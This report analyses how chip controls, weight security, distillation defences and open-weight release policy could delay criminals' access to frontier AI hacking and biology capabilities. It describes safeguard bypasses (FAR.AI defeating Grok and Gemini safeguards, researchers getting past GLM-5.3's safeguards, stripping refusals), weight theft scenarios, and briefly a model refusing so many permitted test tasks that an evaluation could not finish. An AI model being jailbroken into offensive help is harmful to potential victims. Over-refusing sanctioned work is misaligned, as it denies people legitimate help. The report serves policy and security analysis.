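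Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would compare chips on site with declared inventories, tamper-evident cameras would record them between visits, and owners would have to prove that they had destroyed obsolete ones. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that rivals can cooperate, as the United States and Russia did when they secured Soviet nuclear material after 1991, because neither side gains if terrorists get the means to kill large numbers of people.

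The comparison between chips and enriched uranium works well for production, because both come from a few large, complex plants that are hard to hide. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to build and run frontier systems. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the computing power used to train a model correlates more than 95 percent with its performance on standard tests, so controlling chips should control models' abilities.

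That correlation doesn't conflict with the erosion of thresholds. At any one time, the developer with more computing power usually has the better model, but the amount needed for a fixed ability falls sixfold a year, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb. An even bigger difference is that every bomb uses up its own fissile material, while a trained model can be copied at almost no cost and the copies run on a few chips, or on a laptop for the smaller models. Controls modeled on those for uranium can therefore delay the first dangerous model, but they lose most of their force once somebody publishes its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to recognize this, because they also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

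### Which capabilities chip controls can delay

The best argument for controls is that they give defenders more time. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers with the most computing power can use their lead to find and counter threats before weaker actors can pose them. This argument applies well to hacking. If tighter controls added three months to the lag, the window for an open-weight model to match GPT-6.2 Astra would move from March–June 2027 to June–September 2027, and software makers would have three more months to use better models to find flaws.

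Controls can also limit how many copies of a model a group runs at once. If eight chips could support ten simultaneous attacks (an invented figure), a gang attacking 1,000 networks at once would need 800 chips, which are much harder to rent or steal unnoticed. Pilz and colleagues argue that the same limit favors defenders, since large companies can run more and faster copies even when attackers have an equally good model. But this limit is weakening too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same amount of computing could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

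The arguments against controls are strongest where existing models are already good enough for the task. Anyone can download a model that is adequate for fraud, propaganda or attack planning. Limits on data-center chips also wouldn't affect terminal guidance for drones, since a drone's vision software runs on a small commercial module.

| Capability | What chip controls can do | Likely delay for small groups |
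|---|---|---|
| Hacking one network at the level of GPT-6.2 Astra | Slow the developers whose weights criminals would download | None to three months |
| Hacking hundreds of networks at once | Also make it harder to run enough copies | Longer, but shrinking each year |
| Fraud, propaganda and planning advice | Almost nothing | None |
| Drones that steer themselves or choose targets | Almost nothing | None |
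| Biology advice better than that of mid-2025 | Slow the developers of open-weight models | None to three months |
| Narrow biological design tools | Almost nothing | None |

The same short delay could be worth more in biology. A three-month delay to an open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a virus would matter if governments used the time to add safeguards, such as requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Otherwise, it would only postpone the danger.

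Biological design tools are the hardest to restrict by controlling computing power. In three to eight days, a single H800 chip could perform the 10^20 operations that training AlphaFold took, and even the threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order was a thousand times higher than that. To slow the spread of such tools, governments would have to work with the research groups that publish them and the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

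## What the forecasts imply for guarding and releasing model weights

Chip controls become much less effective once a group can get a finished model, so governments and developers also try to control model weights. They can make the weights of closed models harder to steal and limit which weights developers publish. Publication currently matters more because anyone can download an open-weight model that trails the best models by a few months, whereas there is no public evidence that a criminal or armed group has stolen the weights of a leading closed model.

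### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

The usual standard for weight security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop most operations by attackers in that class. RAND is less confident about SL5, since nobody can be sure what the most capable states can do.

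*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions that the table summarizes. The last column combines RAND's examples with the kinds of group that adoption-capacity theory has to cover.

| Attacker class | Security level needed | Size of one operation | Non-state actors that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | SL1 | One person with some security experience, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists and most lone plotters |
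| OC2 | SL2 | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers, or a cell that includes one |
| OC3 | SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Leading ransomware gangs, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | None without a state's help |
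| OC5 | SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's resources | None |

A group's class depends on more than money. The ransomware gang Conti extorted enough in 2021 to pay for an OC4 operation many times over, but OC4 also includes legal cover and the power to intercept communications. Boko Haram's factions could probably raise $10,000, but former members said the factions were short of technical expertise. For this purpose, they belong near the bottom of the scale unless they hire someone.

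RAND puts insiders in OC3 because a robust defense against them takes about as much investment as one against outside criminal groups, although some of the measures differ. SL2 doesn't cover insiders. To reach SL3, a company has to reduce the number of people who can access the weights directly and require everyone else to use software that lets them run a model without copying it.

A company at SL3 should therefore be able to stop most non-state actors that work alone. But RAND defined its classes of attacker in 2024 by numbers of people and dollars, and AI now does some of the work those people would have done. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British institute's hardened test network at a median cost of $168, although nobody was defending the network. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly dangerous. A gang with an OC2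 budget may soon be able to carry out attacks that RAND assumed would take an OC3 team.

### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic has published more detail than most. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's summary, says the company designed its current protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to stop criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. These protections don't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

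Anthropic's February 2026 risk report defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team. Anthropic's stated goal therefore covers the outside gangs in OC3 but not some of the most dangerous OC3 insiders, so it falls short of full SL3.

The company lists ten controls. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and privileged users must log in again every hour. Another control limits how fast data can leave the network, which works because the weights are so large. At 100 kilobytes a second (a hypothetical limit), a terabyte would take almost four months to copy out. The public version of the August report withholds caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't judge how strong those controls are.

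Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company expects to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" but can't promise a particular level of protection against future attackers. The company aims to finish most of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. Open-weight models are forecast to match GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking between March and June 2027, so criminals may have a much better tool before Anthropic finishes that work.

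Most developers keep weights on other companies' computers, so a developer's own security is not enough to protect them. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than its cloud provider, and that Anthropic probably could not stop a spying team inside such a provider. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers because it is building more of its own.

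Much less is known about other companies. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, notes that laboratories don't say publicly which RAND level they have reached. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet the SL4 standard and protect itself against insiders, including chief executives.

SL4 and SL5 would make it harder for companies to work quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think protecting weights is likely to hurt productivity less than protecting research methods, which are spread across people, conversations and documents. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*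 gives developers a first draft of detailed requirements.

### Leaks and break-ins so far

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of an early-access customer. In both cases people outside the developer already had the files, so neither leak required an elaborate break-in.

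More recent incidents have involved access to a model rather than its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies obtained a digital key that could access Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model.

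A developer's mistake can give people access to dangerous capabilities without a break-in. For almost a year, Anthropic accidentally left its human-feedback contractors' traffic without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. A later review found no worrying misuse, but the error had also switched off the logs that would have flagged misuse at the time.

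Criminals have also broken into companies that supply AI developers and their customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions at Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers. In the first, a financially motivated gang took billing information and credentials. In the second, attackers got in through a cloud provider and took datasets and other AI-related data. A gang with that kind of access could plausibly steal model weights from any supplier that holds them.

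### How much delay security buys

Weight security closes only one route to a capability. Its value to a defender depends on when the next route opens:

**delay gained = date the group gets the capability by another route − date it would get it by theft**

If a gang could steal a model on the day of its release, and an open-weight model matches it 4 to 7 months later, perfect security delays the gang by 4 to 7 months at most. A later theft would gain the gang less time. For example, a gang that stole GPT-6.2 Astra's weights in mid-December 2026 and could use them immediately would have its capabilities 3 to 6 months before an open-weight model is forecast to match it.

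Theft isn't certain either, so the average gain is smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weak security gives a 20 percent chance of a theft one month after release, and that an open-weight model catches up after six months. Perfect security would then delay access by 20 percent of five months, or one month on average. The chance of theft could be high even if most attempts fail. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a company that faces 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of losing its weights.

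The table shows the most that security can gain in different situations, assuming that a thief would otherwise strike on the first possible day.

| Situation | When the capability arrives without theft | Most that security can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Released model whose safeguards hold | 4 to 7 months after release | 4 to 7 months |
| Released model whose safeguards fail for the intended use | On the day of release | Nothing |
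| Model finished 3 months before release and matched 5 months after it | 8 months after completion | 8 months |
| Capability that no open-weight developer publishes | Unknown | Possibly years |

Even a delay of a few months is valuable, because it applies to every new model. Good security keeps criminals several months behind the frontier, when they could otherwise have the same models as the companies trying to fix software before criminals attack it.

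Unreleased models need the most protection. In its August report, Anthropic described a stronger model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release. Open-weight developers can't train on the answers of a model that nobody outside the company can use, so they may take longer to match it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), argues that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and objects that Anthropic still has only ASL-3 protections.

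Better security would also delay non-state actors for longer if open-weight developers stopped releasing models with some capabilities. If they all agreed to withhold models that could guide a novice through making a virus, theft would be one of the few remaining ways to get such a model without safeguards, and a single leak could undo the agreement. Better security and limits on publication are therefore each much more useful when a government pursues both.

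Theft by states is the main reason to go beyond SL3. An intelligence service could steal a model and give it to a militia, or let the militia use it on the state's own computers without handing over the weights. Keeping the weights is safer for the state, because a militia with its own copy could sell it or use it against the state's friends. No case of either is publicly known, but Iran's gifts of drones and training to the Houthis show that some states will share valuable technology. Only SL4 or SL5 would be likely to stop the theft.

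### Copying a model without stealing it

A rival can reproduce some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the rival needs only an account.

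Anthropic counts distillation as successful when someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to improve a model at coding, hacking or biology. To make this harder, it shows users summaries of its models' reasoning. For Claude Fable 5, it also has a smaller model paraphrase many of the short notes that appear between actions. Models that Anthropic trained on transcripts with these defenses improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defenses "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

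Blocking distillation could lengthen the access lag, since some open-weight developers would have to find their own training data. It would also make the weights more attractive to steal. Anthropic expects the incentive for theft to grow as it checks customers more carefully and closes other ways to extract a model's abilities.

Developers can also lose their lead when research methods leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an employee can give away a valuable method in a conversation, whereas stealing weights means moving terabytes of data. The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit some of the human mistakes that expose such methods. A gang couldn't do much with a new training method because it has no large cluster of chips, but an open-weight developer could. A method that halves the computing needed for training could move that developer ahead by roughly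 the whole access lag.

### The arguments over publishing weights

A developer can't take back weights it has published, and RAND sees no further value in guarding particular copies. Governments have a little more leverage over very large models. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, has noted that legal takedown requests are more likely to work on models that need commercial data centers. But a large model runs on about sixteen chips, so a group that owns or quietly rents that many could keep using it.

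Advocates of open release say it helps defenders. Clem Delangue, whose company Hugging Face defended itself with GLM-5.2, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. NTIA pointed out that open weights also let hospitals and banks use AI without sending private records to another company. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat earlier experiments without asking the developer for permission.

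Trust is another argument for open release. In a July 2026 working draft, the security engineer Eric Rescorla argues that users of a hosted model have to trust the provider with their data and rely on the model's answers. Running a model locally is somewhat safer, but an untrustworthy developer could have trained it to behave maliciously. Rescorla therefore wants trusted developers to offer open-weight models as well as hosted ones, because people who need a local model will otherwise have to get one from someone else. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced open weights and that researchers think this is narrowing its gap with the United States.

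Critics reply that attackers benefit sooner than defenders. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told TechCrunch that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

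Closed models have serious weaknesses too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to defeat the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request. But their developers can fix those weaknesses for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version, which criminals have no reason to switch to.

The case for releasing model weights is strongest where defenders can use the same model to protect themselves, for example by finding flaws in their own software. It is weaker for biology, because a model that helps someone make a virus doesn't supply hospitals with a vaccine against it. Developers should therefore consider each capability separately when deciding whether to release a model. Releasing a model that can hack does less harm if defenders have already had an equally capable one for several months.

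Developers should compare a new model with those that people can already download. If an equally dangerous one is available, releasing the new model adds little risk. But every developer can make this argument about a model that is only slightly better than the last one, and after several such releases the public will have a much more dangerous model, even though no single release looked reckless.

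### Partial release, testing and resistant training

Developers have options between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model secret. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public but offers Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights and fewer filters, only to invited organizations. An open-weight developer can keep similar control for a while by running a new model on its own service before publishing the weights.

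In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks to work on the safeguards, adding to a lag of more than four months. The safeguards did little, since Anthropic's researchers later got past them in most simulated tests. A longer delay would have helped more if Z.ai had used it to give software makers early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Testers should remove a model's refusals before measuring what it can do, because users can remove them cheaply and criminals would use that version. Testers also need to finish before the developer publishes the weights, because afterwards defenders can only prepare for attacks.

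The White House has a voluntary framework under which the government examines certain closed frontier models for hacking risk. The Next Web reported that it didn't yet cover open-weight models, whose release puts hacking abilities within a gang's reach. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and would have little reason to join an American program anyway. Reviewing a closed model still gives useful warning, since open-weight models will probably have similar abilities within months.

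Some researchers are trying to train models that are hard to misuse even after release. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model has little dangerous knowledge to share even if someone removes its refusals. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried this with biology on a model of 6.9 billion parameters. The model still lacked most of the dangerous knowledge after they trained it on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Leaving the material out didn't worsen its performance on unrelated tasks.

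This is promising, but an attacker could easily afford to retrain the model. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, computing for 300 million tokens would cost only about $15 to $70 for a model of that size. The protection comes from the harder tasks of collecting the right text and judging whether the results are correct. The filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it. The approach suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can find and fix software flaws already has most of the knowledge needed to exploit them.

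### The June 2026 order to restrict models by nationality

Governments can also try to control who uses a closed model. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to GovConWire.

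Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. It supported a government power to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

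The government first let US organizations it considered trustworthy use Mythos again, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models. On June 30, 18 days after the order, Anthropic announced that officials had relaxed the controls. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

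The order shows that a government can shut down a closed model within hours, which it could not do with open weights. But nationality is a poor way to identify dangerous users. Under the order's terms, an American criminal would have kept access, while a British hospital's security team would have lost it. A foreign group could also have used an American's account, much as Boko Haram's units relied on contacts outside Nigeria to set up their accounts.

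Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. Such checks might let a developer obey the next order without cutting off every user, but customers would have to hand over identity documents, and criminals could use stolen ones. The order did not restrict models that people could run themselves. On June 16, while Fable and Mythos were switched off, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which was much weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview but which anyone could download and keep.
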